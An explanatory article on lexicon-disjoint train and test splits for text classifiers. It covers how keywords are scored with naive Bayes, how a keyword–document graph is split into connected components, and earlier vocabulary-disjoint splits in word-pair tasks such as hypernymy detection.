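# Lexicon-disjoint train and test splits: testing whether text classifiers generalise beyond keywords

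## What is a lexicon-disjoint split, and what question does it answer?

A lexicon-disjoint split divides a collection of labelled texts into a training set and a test set so that the words and phrases that most strongly indicate a class do not occur in both. The rest of the language stays much the same. The split is used to test how well a classifier does without the phrases it relied on in training.

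Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email filters separate spam from other mail, archives file scientific papers by subject, and film review classifiers mark reviews as positive or negative. Words such as "great", "awesome", "awful" and "pathetic" are very informative cues for reviews (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026), but a classifier may learn these cues and little else.

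### Training sets, test sets and random splits

Most text classifiers learn from labelled examples. A researcher collects reviews that already have a label, such as a star rating, and divides them into a training set and a test set. The researcher trains the classifier on the training set and holds back the test set until training is finished. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test reviews it labels correctly. If half the test reviews are positive, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

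Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets of which only 100 are about a particular pie company. A program that always answers "not about pie" would be 99.99% accurate but would find none of those 100 tweets. So anyone comparing two splits of one dataset has to keep the class balance (the share of examples in each class) the same in both.

Many researchers also set aside a validation set, on which they try out different settings before touching the test set. The words in it can affect which settings they choose. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), a program must decide, for a pair of words such as "cat" and "animal", whether the first names a kind of the second. When the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning favoured lexical memorisation, which means learning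 which label goes with a particular word. The tuned model then did less well than it might have on a test set with different words.

Researchers usually divide the data with a random split, in which they shuffle the texts and hold out a fixed fraction, say a fifth, for testing. For decades, according to Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, the only common requirement was that the training and test data be different. A random split meets that requirement, but as Larson and Shah (2026) point out in *Splytters*, it also tends to put similar texts on both sides, so a model can score well by interpolating between training examples close to the test examples. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tried seven language tasks and found that models scored higher on random splits than on fresh samples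 of the same sort of text in all seven.

Suppose, for film reviews, that the training set contains many like these two inventions:

- Positive: "Great movie. We stayed to the end of the credits."
- Negative: "Awful. I wanted my money back by the interval."

Suppose also that a classifier picks up just two rules from them: "great movie" means positive and "awful" means negative. For any other review it outputs a label at random. A random split sends plenty of reviews with the same two phrases to the test set. If 900 of 1,000 test reviews contain one of the phrases, and the phrase always points the right way, the classifier gets those 900 right along with about half of the remaining 100. That is an accuracy of about 95%. Then comes this one:

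- "I have seen it three times and would happily go again tomorrow."

Any reader could tell that the writer liked the film, but the classifier can only guess at random. Its accuracy would be about 50% on a test set made up entirely of such reviews. Only the choice of test reviews differs between the two cases.

Real classifiers need more than two phrases to work well. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two computer science students to list words that mark a film review as good or bad, then classified balanced sets of reviews by counting those words. The two lists were only 58% and 64% accurate, largely because so many reviews contained none of the listed words. A list of fourteen items, chosen by the researchers after looking at word counts that included the test data, reached 69%. A support vector machine, a standard learning method, reached 82.9% using the presence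 or absence of 16,165 single words in each review. In practice, then, keyword reliance means thousands of learned weights, many of them small, and some attached to items that people would be unlikely to list, such as "still", which was a useful positive sign, and the question mark, which was a negative one.

A classifier of this kind is a bag-of-words model. Its input records which words a text contains, and often how many times, but not how they are arranged. The units can also be n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, so that "not good" counts as one 2-gram. Such a model cannot use a word that was absent from training. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods, multiplies together the probabilities of a text's words under each class, and Jurafsky and Martin explain that it usually drops unknown words. In their worked example, dropping "with" from the test sentence "predictable with no fun"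 does no harm, but dropping a word like "awful" from a text would remove evidence of its sentiment.

### Keeping only the keywords apart

Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, designed a test for that kind of loss. They used a simple classifier to find the words and phrases, up to five words long, that most strongly indicated each class. They call these "lexicons", but elsewhere in the field a lexicon is usually a whole list of words, so "keywords" is a plainer term. They then divided each dataset so that none of the keywords selected for a class appeared in both its training and its test texts, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same data. The accuracy gap is the accuracy on the random split minus the accuracy on the lexicon-disjoint split. It was between about 5 and 25 percentage points for the classifiers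 they ran on both splits.

Their material included film reviews, which they sorted into five classes by rating, and abstracts of scientific papers, which they sorted by subject. Some of the keywords that Sachan and colleagues list from the two sides look like this:

| Class | Keywords in training texts | Keywords in test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive reviews | "absolutely amazing", "fantastic movie" | "outstanding performance", "very impressive" |
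| Negative reviews | "disappointed", "movie sucks" | "not a good", "no plot in movie" |
| Computer vision papers | "image segmentation", "super resolution" | "pose estimation", "optical flow" |
| Robotics papers | "motion planning", "humanoid robot" | "multi robot", "extended kalman filter" |

Only the selected keywords are disjoint. Most words still appear in both the training and test sets, and these can include the individual words in a keyword. Among the moderately positive reviews, for example, "good experience" is a training keyword and "movie is good" is a test keyword, so a classifier tested on the second phrase has already been trained on "good" in the first.

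Some researchers separate whole vocabularies. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of related words as examples, and a training pair with "body" and "leg" rules out any test pair with "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". This condition is much stricter, and it removes many examples even when each is only a word pair, since any pair with one word in the training vocabulary and the other in the test vocabulary must be dropped. Under a similar rule, the dataset in the hypernymy paper shrank from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. The rule would be impractical for film reviews, because almost all pairs of reviews share at least one word.

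Either way the researcher creates a distribution shift on purpose. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in testing or in use. Hupkes and colleagues describe the possible shifts by writing the joint probability of a text x and its label y as a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is how common a text is, and the second is how likely each label is given the text. Sachan and colleagues assume that their split changes only the first factor, which statisticians call covariate shift. Reviews that call a film "awful" appear on only one side of the split, but they would be just as negative on the other. The second factor would change if the same text took a different label in a different setting. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but not in a review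 of mascara.

### The hypothesis and the practical motive

Bag-of-words models were already known to depend on keywords. Sachan and colleagues were interested in neural networks, which had by then outperformed the older models on many classification tasks. The argument for large networks drew on the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. On this view, a network's lower layers represent words and short phrases, and its higher layers combine them into longer expressions. Sachan and colleagues doubted that networks worked this way. They hypothesised that networks, like any method that learns only to tell classes apart, use whatever signal separates the classes in the training data, and that this signal consists largely of keywords. A high score on a random split can't show which account is right, because keywords also help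 classify the test examples in such a split.

They also had a practical reason. New terms enter the literature when scientists discover phenomena or prove theorems. A program that sorts papers by subject should still recognise from the rest of the text that a paper introducing such a term belongs to, for example, optics or discrete mathematics. A lexicon-disjoint split simulates this situation with existing papers. "Optical flow" was not new to computer vision in 2018, but the training papers in that class did not contain it, so it was much like a new term for a classifier that learned only from those papers.

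### Three abilities the test might measure

At least three different abilities would help a classifier do well on such a split, and they are easy to confuse.

One ability is coping with unseen keywords. A classifier that has learned from "fantastic movie" could recognise "outstanding performance" as praise if it had another source of knowledge about what "outstanding" means, as neural classifiers often do. Those in the 2018 experiments started from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Sachan and colleagues computed these vectors from the training and test texts combined, without using labels, so a network could have had a fair representation of "outstanding" before the test began. That would not be true of a term coined last week. This ability doesn't require understanding sentences, because averaging the vectors of the words in a review might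 be enough.

Another is using context, meaning everything in the text besides the keywords. The reviewer who saw the film three times used no word of praise except perhaps "happily", but "again" and "three times" suggest a good review. Each of these clues is weak. Most of them appear on both sides of a lexicon-disjoint split, so a classifier that has learned to add them up would lose less accuracy when the keywords change. This doesn't require attention to word order, so a bag-of-words model with well-chosen weights could in principle do it.

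The third ability is composing meaning from word order, which a count of single words cannot capture. "The film was great, not awful" and "The film was awful, not great" contain the same six words but need opposite labels. Counting words can also fail on longer texts. Pang and colleagues found that reviewers often build up an expectation in order to disappoint it. One review opens by saying that the film "should be brilliant", praises the plot and the actors, and ends by saying that it "can't hold up". Most of the review's evaluative words are positive. Pang and colleagues also quote "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which contains no obviously negative word.

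Word order seems to decide a minority of cases, so a classifier without this third ability can still get a high score on an ordinary test. Pang and colleagues got no improvement on film reviews from adding 2-grams to single words; the accuracy of their support vector machine went from 82.9% to 82.7%. In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham, Bui and colleagues tested classifiers built on BERT and two of its relatives, language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. They took single sentences from film reviews that the classifiers had labelled correctly and shuffled the words at random. The classifiers still labelled about 84% of them correctly, where chance would give 50%. But *Baseline Needs More Love* (2018) reports a noticeable drop in accuracy on Yelp reviews when a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, learned from shuffled text. It points to phrases such as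 "not great" and "is just okay", which lose their force when their words are separated.

A low score on a lexicon-disjoint split could come from a weakness in any of the three abilities, because the split does not separate them cleanly. Hupkes and colleagues define compositionality as systematically recombining elements that a model has already learned, so a strict test of it would keep the elements familiar and change only their combinations. Some test keywords fit that description. A classifier that has seen "good" in praise and "not" in varied reviews would have to combine them to interpret "not a good". Other keywords, such as "very impressive", may require only knowing a synonym, and in many reviews the surrounding text indicates the label whatever the keyword is. The hypothesis of the 2018 paper concerns the third ability, its example of the new scientific term mostly concerns the second,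 and the word vectors help with the first.

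## Where did the idea of keeping words apart come from?

Researchers began separating vocabularies a few years before the 2018 paper, in tasks where each example is only a pair of words. One was hypernymy detection, which means recognising, for example, that a cat is a kind of animal. Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) point out in *HyperLex* that this knowledge lets us infer from "a cat is in the garden" that an animal is in the garden.

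The standard method in the mid-2010s was to take the vectors of both words in a pair, join them end to end or subtract one from the other, and train a classifier on the result. These classifiers did well on random splits. In 2015, Omer Levy, Steffen Remus and colleagues concluded in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* that the classifiers mostly learned a property of one word in the pair rather than how the two words were related.

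### Ignoring half of the pair

Suppose the training pairs include "dog" and "animal", "cat" and "animal", and "cow" and "animal", all labelled as correct. A classifier can get all three right by learning that "animal" is usually the broader term. It will then accept any pair ending in "animal", whatever the first word is. This is lexical memorisation, and a linear classifier is especially prone to it. Given the joined vectors of a first word x and a second word y, it computes

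score(x, y) = a · v(x) + b · v(y) + c

where v(x) and v(y) are the two vectors and training sets a, b and c. If "plant" replaces "animal" as the second word, the score changes by b · (v(plant) − v(animal)), which doesn't depend on x at all. So a classifier that prefers "animal" to "plant" for "cat" must prefer it by exactly the same margin for "oak".

One way to check for this is to hide the first word of each pair from the classifier. Vu and Shwartz (2018) did so in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, using BLESS, a set of 26,554 word pairs labelled with one of five relations or as unrelated. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). On a random split, their best linear classifier scored 84.4 from the second word alone and 83.8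 from the two joined vectors. More flexible, non-linear classifiers did improve with the first word, from 89.3 to 94.0.

The effect also shows up in individual predictions. For HyperLex, people rated from 0 to 10 how far one thing is a type of another. They rated "plant" as a type of "animal" at 0.13 and "mammal" at 10. A linear regression model that Vulić and colleagues trained on such ratings predicted 6.95 for "plant", 7.14 for "mammal" and 6.94 for "rib" as types of "animal".

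### Separate vocabularies and discarded pairs

Levy and colleagues proposed splitting the data so that the training and test sets share no words. If "animal" is in the training vocabulary, no test pair contains it, so a classifier can't improve its test score by learning that "animal" is usually the broader term. The drawback is that every pair with one word from each vocabulary has to be discarded.

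A rough calculation shows how expensive this is. If words paired up at random, a set that received a share q of the vocabulary would keep a share q² of the pairs. To end up with 70% of the surviving pairs for training, 25% for testing and 5% for validation, a researcher would have to divide the vocabulary about 54 : 32 : 14. Only about 41% of the pairs would survive (0.54² + 0.32² + 0.14²). Real words don't pair up at random, but the estimate is close to what happened in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, where Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan aimed for these proportions and kept 40%:

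| Split | Training pairs | Test pairs | Validation pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49,475 | 17,670 | 3,534 | 70,679 |
| Separate vocabularies | 20,335 | 6,610 | 1,350 | 28,295 |

Part of the loss came from giving the validation set its own vocabulary. Levy and colleagues had separated only the training and test words, and took their validation pairs from the training side. Shwartz and colleagues separated the validation words too, so that tuning, of the learning rate for instance, would not favour memorisation. By the same rough calculation, a two-way division at 75 : 25 would keep about 54% of the pairs, so the third vocabulary adds considerably to the loss. Vu and Shwartz also gave their validation set a separate vocabulary.

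### How much the scores fell

Shwartz and colleagues compared six methods on both splits. Some used word vectors, and others used paths, the chains of words and grammatical links that connect two words in a sentence, such as "X is a Y". Their own neural network, HypeNET, could use paths alone or paths and word vectors together.

| Method | F1, random split | F1, separate vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
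| Exact paths | 0.589 | 0.556 |
| Exact and generalised paths | 0.676 | 0.624 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Generality measure, no training pairs | 0.589 | 0.464 |
| Classifier on word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, paths and word vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 |

Lexical memorisation may not explain all of this. The method in the fourth row compares how general the contexts of two words are, and it learns nothing from the training pairs. The researchers only chose a threshold and one other setting on the validation set. It still lost 0.125, slightly more than the classifier on word vectors. Either the remaining test pairs were harder or the settings carried over less well, and neither involves remembering "animal". The trained methods also had less than half as many pairs to learn from.

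Shwartz and colleagues blamed HypeNET's own drop in performance on over-generalisation. On the random split, the network learned specific paths, such as "X is Y published" for magazines and "X is Y produced" for films. On the split with separate vocabularies, it learned only the general path "X is Y" for these relations. That path also matches "chocolate is a big problem", even though chocolate is not a kind of problem.

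Even when the test words are new, a classifier may not have to learn the relation. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) trained a separate classifier for each of nine relations to recognise pairs such as "know" and "knew" from the difference between their word vectors. They separated the training and test vocabularies, then added random word pairs to the test set in stages, up to five times its original size. Precision fell quickly as they added the random pairs. In an earlier test without separate vocabularies, one classifier had accepted "turn" and "took" as a verb and its past tense, so it had learned which kinds of word go together but not that they must be forms of the same verb.

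Vylomova and colleagues then added wrong pairs to the training set, some made by reversing correct pairs and others by replacing the second word with one from another pair with the same relation. Precision then dropped only slightly, even with new words. Recall was much lower, but with the largest number of random pairs the overall F1 was still better than before. A vocabulary split prevents a classifier from relying on memorised words, but testing whether it has learned anything about the relation also requires suitable wrong pairs.

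### Is a test with only new words realistic?

Shwartz and colleagues had doubts about the split they were using. They argued that in most applications the pair is new but at least one of its words is not. If "animal" is often the broader term in the training pairs, a program can learn a useful prior probability for new pairs that contain it, and it would be odd to forbid the program to use that information. They suspected that pairs of two unseen words were too rare to justify training under such a restriction. Vulić and colleagues noted this objection in HyperLex and released both a random split and one with separate vocabularies.

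Publishing both splits makes sense because they test different things. A random split is a fair test for someone who wants to fill gaps in an existing dictionary of concepts, where the new pairs contain mostly familiar words. Someone who wants to know whether the program has learned what "a kind of" means, or who expects a lot of new vocabulary, needs the split with separate vocabularies. In HyperLex, the choice of split affected whether training appeared to help. On the random split, the trained regression models did better than an untrained measure of how similar the two word vectors were. With separate vocabularies, almost all of the ordinary regression models failed to beat that measure. Some of the reversal may come from the smaller training set, and some from the share of verbs in the test set, which rose from 17.3% to 26.4%, because similarity measures happened to suit verbs.

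Vu and Shwartz thought that neither split was realistic enough. Even when all the test words are new, their vectors may be close to those of training words, so a classifier can memorise regions of the vector space instead of individual words. They preferred to hold out a whole subject area.

### When do two words count as the same?

Even just keeping words apart requires deciding whether "leg" and "legs" are one word or two. Rozner, Potts and Mahowald (2021) showed in *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* that this decision can matter a lot. A cryptic clue combines a definition of the answer with wordplay on its letters. Answers often recur, so their 142,380 clues from *The Guardian* had only 55,783 different answers. They trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to produce answers from clues.

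On a random split, T5 solved 16.3% of the test clues. When all clues with the same answer were kept in the same set, it solved 3.2%. That rule still allows "abdicate" in training and "abdicates" in testing, so Rozner and colleagues also tried keeping all answers that begin with the same two letters in the same set. The score fell to 1.1%, and they attributed part of this further drop to inflected forms. A larger version of T5, on clues from other newspapers, solved 53.2%, 10.9% and 4.9% on the same three kinds of split.

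There is good evidence here that the strictest test set was not simply harder. A solver built from hand-written rules, which has no training answers to remember, scored 7.3% on both the random split and the two-letter split. On the random split, T5 solved only 2.8% of the test clues whose answers were missing from training, close to its score when the researchers deliberately kept training and test answers apart.

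The two-letter rule groups unrelated words such as "abacus" and "abdicate", and it would not group "go" with "went". This does little harm with crosswords, because each clue has one answer and can move to either set without loss. With word pairs, each unnecessary grouping could lose more data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* therefore splits by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. Splitting by lemma can still put related words in different sets, since "approve" and "approval" are separate dictionary entries.

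Cao and colleagues (2026) used the split to test probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, on identifying the relation between two nouns. After they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, F1 was no higher than 0.27 for any of six relations, including hypernymy. They didn't run a random split for comparison, so this doesn't show how much shared words would have helped. But they describe an earlier experiment by Ravichander and colleagues (2020) with the language model BERT, in which a hypernymy probe was less than 60% accurate when both words were new and more than 90% accurate when only the broader term was new. If one familiar word can make that much difference, researchers have good reason to discard pairs that combine a training word with a test word.

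### From pairs to whole documents

How hard it is to keep words apart depends on how many words in each example have to stay on the same side of the split. *3D-EX* (Almeman, Sheikhi and Espinosa-Anke, 2023) is a collection of dictionary entries that each define one term, so all the entries for a term can go into the same set and no entry has to straddle the split. On the task of guessing which dictionary a definition came from, the average F1 was 0.68 on the random split and 0.60 when the training and test sets shared no terms.

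Documents are much harder to separate by vocabulary than single terms or word pairs. If a researcher assigned each word to training or testing by coin toss, all k different words in a text would land on the same side with probability 2^(1−k). That probability is 1 for a single term, 1/2 for a pair and 1/512 for a text of only ten different words. This is why Sachan and colleagues separated only selected keywords and let the rest of the vocabulary overlap.

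Moving from word pairs to documents also changes the test. A pair of new words contains nothing familiar, whereas a film review with new keywords still has a hundred or more ordinary words around them, most of which appeared in training. The researcher still has to decide how to treat inflected forms, such as whether "disappointing" may appear in the test set if "disappointed" is a training keyword. A review also often contains several keywords, and each links it to other reviews that contain further keywords. The researcher therefore has to keep whole chains of documents on the same side of the split, and can find them by treating the keywords as a graph.

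## How is such a split built, step by step?

Sachan and colleagues first convert all text to lower case and separate words from punctuation, so that "Great movie" and "great movie" count as the same phrase. They then build the split in three steps. They choose keywords for each class, link each keyword to the documents that contain it, and divide the documents so that no keyword is linked to documents in both the training set and the test set.

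### Scoring the keywords

The candidates are all the runs of one to five words in the dataset. A review of 280 words, about the average length in the larger film dataset, contains 1,390 of them (280 single words, 279 two-word runs and so on down to 276 five-word runs), though some will be repeats.

Each n-gram has a weight in each text, called tf-idf, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The weight is high if the n-gram occurs often in that text and in few other texts. In its basic form, for an n-gram w, a text d and a collection of N texts, it is

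tf-idf(w, d) = (occurrences of w in d) × ln(N / number of texts that contain w)

In a collection of 10,000 reviews, "movie" might appear in 8,000, so each occurrence has a weight of ln(1.25), or 0.22. If a phrase appears in only 20 reviews, each occurrence has a weight of ln(500), or 6.2.

Sachan and colleagues then train a multinomial naive Bayes classifier on these weights. They don't need its predictions at this stage, only the probabilities it learns. For each class c and n-gram w, it estimates

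P(w | c) = (T(w, c) + α) / (T(c) + αV)

where T(w, c) is the total weight of w in the texts of class c, T(c) is the total weight of all n-grams in that class, and V is the number of different n-grams. The constant α keeps the probability above zero when w never occurs in the class. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.naive_bayes.MultinomialNB*, a widely used implementation, α is 1 by default. The model normally requires whole-number counts, but fractions such as tf-idf weights "may also work".

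The researcher trains this classifier on the entire dataset, including texts that will later go into the test set, because both sides of the split need keywords. This doesn't give the classifiers under test an unfair advantage, since the keyword list is used only to divide the texts.

The last part of the scoring is to divide each n-gram's weight in a class by its lowest weight in any class:

score(w, c) = P(w | c) / (lowest P(w | c′) in any class c′)

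With two classes and some invented probabilities, the scores come out like this:

| N-gram | Probability in positive reviews | Probability in negative reviews | Score for positive | Score for negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great movie" | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 8 | 1 |
| "awful" | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 1 | 10 |
| "film" | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |

"Film" is the most common of the three, but it scores only 1 because it is equally common in both classes. Sachan and colleagues keep the k n-grams with the highest scores in each class. They set k to 1,500 for film reviews and 150 for scientific abstracts, which gives at most 7,500 keywords for the five rating classes and 19,050 for the 127 subjects.

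They divide "feature weights" but don't specify whether these are probabilities or logarithms of probabilities. Software often stores logarithms because the product of many small probabilities can be too small for a computer to represent. Dividing logarithms, however, would give the wrong keywords. If "great movie" has a probability of 0.004 in positive reviews and 0.0005 in negative ones, the logarithms are −5.52 and −7.60. Dividing both by the lowest value, −7.60, gives the phrase a higher score for negative reviews (1) than for positive ones (0.73). The published lists have "fantastic movie" under the most positive class, which fits probabilities. Anyone rebuilding the split should therefore convert logarithms back to probabilities before dividing.

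With many classes, the score is a fairly lenient test of whether a phrase is specific to one class. A phrase with a probability of 0.004 in robotics, 0.003 in computer vision and 0.0005 in number theory scores 8 for robotics and 6 for computer vision, though it barely distinguishes the two. Among 127 subjects, most technical phrases will be absent from at least one, so α determines their lowest probability. That probability is the same for every phrase absent from the largest class, so the ranking of these phrases within a subject depends only on how probable they are there. This may be why the published keywords include well-established terms such as "information retrieval" and "motion planning".

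Using tf-idf weights changes most scores only a little, because the second factor in the formula is the same in every class and mostly cancels out in the division. The effect is larger for phrases that are absent from a class. For example, suppose a phrase occurs once in each of 20 positive reviews, out of 10,000 reviews in all, and never in a negative one. If the two classes have the same total weight and α is 1, plain counts give a score of 21, and tf-idf weights give about 125 (20 × 6.2 + 1). The weighting therefore favours rare phrases that occur in only one class.

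### Other ways to choose keywords

Sachan and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a support vector machine, but preferred naive Bayes because it selected "the most diverse set of features". They don't report a measure of diversity or results for splits built from the other lists. Naive Bayes scores each n-gram separately, so its list can still contain near-duplicates. If "not a good" is a keyword, adding "not a good movie" takes another of the k places without restricting the split further, because every review containing the longer phrase also contains the shorter one.

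*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for training classifiers to depend less on keywords, compared a frequency score with one based on a trained model. To calculate the frequency score, it joined all the texts of each class into one document and computed tf-idf from these documents. On Amazon reviews in 50 product classes, this score favoured words such as "305" and "forerunner", which probably come from reviews of the Garmin Forerunner 305, a running watch.

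This preference follows from the formula. The second factor is ln(50), or 3.9, for a word that occurs in only one class, and ln(2), or 0.69, for a word that occurs in 25 classes. The first factor always lies between 0.5 and 1 in the version that Moon and colleagues used. A word that occurs once in the whole dataset therefore scores at least 1.96, while even the most frequent word in a class scores at most 0.69 if half the classes contain it.

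For the other score, they first trained a classifier built on the language model BERT. The model computes attention values, which determine how strongly each word contributes to its representation of the whole text. For each word, they averaged these values over its occurrences in each text, then added up the averages across all texts. The resulting keywords included "watch" and "chips", which are more informative about the product and worked better in their training method.

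Attention scores are less obviously suitable for a lexicon-disjoint split. They come from one model, so the split would be tailored to that model, and a comparison with other models might be unfair. They also favour words that occur in many texts. "Watch" presumably appears in most reviews of watches, and if it were a keyword, all of those reviews would have to go on the same side of the split. By contrast, a word such as "305" is easy to keep on one side, but few classifiers would lose much accuracy without it. The score that Sachan and colleagues used falls somewhere between these extremes, since a phrase must be distinctive to score well but also scores higher if it is frequent in its class.

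Moon and colleagues got better results from a single ranking of all words than from choosing the same number of words in each class. A single ranking would be a problem for a split, because a class with no keywords in the ranking would have none to separate between the training and test sets.

### From keywords to a graph

For each class, Sachan and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every keyword and a node for every document. They link each keyword to the documents that contain it and add no other links.

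They then find the graph's connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all be reached from one another but not from any node outside the group. To find one, a program starts with any document, collects its keywords, then collects every document containing any of those keywords, then those documents' keywords, and so on until it finds nothing new. It then starts again with a document it has not yet reached. The documents in the largest component go into the training set, and all other documents go into the test set.

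Here is an invented class of seven positive reviews with four keywords:

| Review | Text | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Great movie for a rainy Sunday." | "great movie" |
| B | "A fantastic movie for adults and a great movie for children." | "fantastic movie", "great movie" |
| C | "Fantastic movie. I cried twice." | "fantastic movie" |
| D | "My brother chose it, and it was a fantastic movie." | "fantastic movie" |
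| E | "An outstanding performance in a very impressive debut." | "outstanding performance", "very impressive" |
| F | "The sets are very impressive." | "very impressive" |
| G | "I have seen it three times and would happily go again tomorrow." | none |

Starting from A, the program finds "great movie", which leads to B. Review B also contains "fantastic movie", which leads to C and D. These four reviews and two keywords form the largest component, with six nodes. E, F and their two keywords form another, and G is a component by itself. So A, B, C and D go into the training set, and E, F and G go into the test set. A and C have no keyword in common, but they must stay together because B contains both of their keywords.

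G is in the test set only because it contains no keyword. Every other review without a keyword also goes into the test set, unless its class has so few links that the largest component is a single document. The number of such reviews in the test set affects how the accuracy gap should be interpreted.

### How one document can merge a class

Now suppose that the class has an eighth review:

- H: "A fantastic movie with an outstanding performance by the lead."

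H links "fantastic movie" to "outstanding performance", so it connects the two larger components. A, B, C, D, E, F and H now all have to go into the training set. Only G is left for testing, and it contains no keywords, so the test set would contain no new ones.

When the test set is too small compared with the training set, Sachan and colleagues start again with fewer keywords. If "outstanding performance" has the lowest score of the four keywords, they drop it first. The only keyword left in H is then "fantastic movie", so H no longer connects the components. The training set is A, B, C, D and H, and the test set is E, F and G. That is 0.6 test reviews for every training review, the ratio they kept in their two larger datasets. The smaller list makes this split possible, but "outstanding performance", a strong cue, now occurs in both a training review (H) and a test review (E).

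A rough calculation shows how easily a class can merge. Let it have n documents and k keywords, and let each keyword occur in m documents picked at random. Each keyword then leads to m documents, and each of these contains about km/n other keywords. One keyword therefore leads to about km²/n others. If that number is greater than 1, each step tends to reach more keywords than the one before, and a single component is likely to take in most of the documents that contain any keyword. The tipping point is

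m = √(n/k)

The larger film dataset has about 2.55 million reviews, or 510,000 per class if its five classes were equal in size. With 1,500 keywords, the tipping point would be about 18 reviews per keyword. For the scientific abstracts, with an average of about 8,700 per subject and 150 keywords, it would be about 8 abstracts per keyword. A word such as "disappointed", one of the published keywords, surely occurs in far more than 18 of half a million negative reviews. Real keywords don't occur at random, but the calculation suggests that a large component is normal. Halving the number of keywords would raise the tipping point by only about 40%. Removing the most common keywords would break up the graph faster, but a classifier is likely to rely on those the most.

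*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more extreme version of this problem in programs that read words in photographs. The plan was to divide letter pairs between training and testing, and to test only on words made entirely of test pairs. Out of a vocabulary of 88,000 words, this left 159 strings, mostly abbreviations and brand names such as "kfc" and "mvp", because almost every ordinary word contains common letter pairs. A keyword list similarly has to leave out most of the words in the language.

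Extra conditions can also merge components. A researcher might want to keep all reviews of the same film together, so that a classifier can't benefit from recognising the film. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied the effect of combining conditions in six collections of instructions and similar texts. One was Doc2Dial, which has 31,602 passages from 488 documents about government services. When they linked only passages with nearly the same wording, the largest component held 1.3% of the passages. When they linked only passages from the same document, it held 1.6%. With both kinds of link, it held 98.8%. In four of the other collections, the largest component stayed below 14% even with both kinds of link, so combining conditions doesn't always put most of the texts in one component.

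Zheng and Xu recorded two figures that are useful to check before dividing any dataset. One is the largest component's share of the documents. The other is the effective number of components,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of all the components. For the seven reviews above, the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the effective number is 2.3. After H joins the class, it falls to 1.3. Doc2Dial with both kinds of link still had 18 components, but their effective number was only 1.02, because nearly all the passages were in one of them.

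### Other ways to divide the documents

Sachan and colleagues also tried spectral partitioning, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph to find a cut that breaks relatively few links, but it didn't give them balanced parts. Even a balanced cut would not have been enough, because each broken link leaves a keyword on one side and a document that contains it on the other. The researcher would still have to drop the document or allow the keyword on both sides.

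Dropping documents can be worthwhile if only a few of them hold a component together. Removing H from the eight reviews restores the original split and keeps each of the four keywords on one side. The benchmark *Lo-Hi* (2023) applies the idea to molecules, linking those with similar structures. 95% of the molecules fell into one component. A simple method divided them by their basic chemical skeletons and then discarded any test molecule too similar to a training molecule. For a 90:10 split, this removed 17.0% of one dataset and 14.2% of another. An algorithm that searched for a small set of molecules whose removal would break up the component removed only 1.5% and 3.8%.

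The exact search was too slow for a dataset of 6,000 molecules, so the researchers first had to group similar molecules into clusters. A collection of film reviews can be hundreds of times larger. Dropping the reviews that connect components can also bias the collection, because those reviews each contain at least two keywords and the remaining ones have fewer on average. The random split used for comparison should therefore come from the same reduced collection.

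Another option is to divide a component where its links are sparse. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) do this in *Refnd*, a program for dividing biological data. They use an algorithm that finds densely linked groups, called communities, inside each component. They put each community on one side of the split, then remove any training item that still has a link to a test item. They expect to remove few items, because communities have few links between them. In a keyword graph, though, one common keyword can link thousands of documents. If "great movie" occurred in even one test review, every training review that contained it would have to be removed.

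*RankAlign* (2025), a paper on making language models more consistent, reports a similar outcome for word pairs. It represented each word as a node and each pair as a link, then used the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, which starts with two groups of nodes and swaps nodes between them to reduce the number of links that cross. The split had 2,676 training pairs and 419 test pairs, compared with 3,000 and 1,000 in the random split. Each lost link loses only one pair, but one misplaced keyword can affect many documents, so the algorithm would have to count losses differently for documents.

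If the largest component always goes to the training set, its keywords are never used for testing. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* avoids this problem for word pairs by using cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with a different part of the data held out each time, and by making a new vocabulary split for each round. With documents, this works only if each component is small enough to hold out. If one contains 60% of a class, holding it out leaves at most 40% of that class for training.

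### What exactly does the split guarantee?

The split guarantees that no final keyword of a class occurs in both that class's training documents and its test documents. If a training document and a test document of the class both contained the keyword, both would be linked to it. They would then be in the same component, and the method never divides a component.

This assumes that each class's graph contains only that class's documents. Sachan and colleagues don't state this explicitly, but it is the natural reading. If every graph contained all the documents, the same document could be assigned to the training set based on one class's graph and to the test set based on another's.

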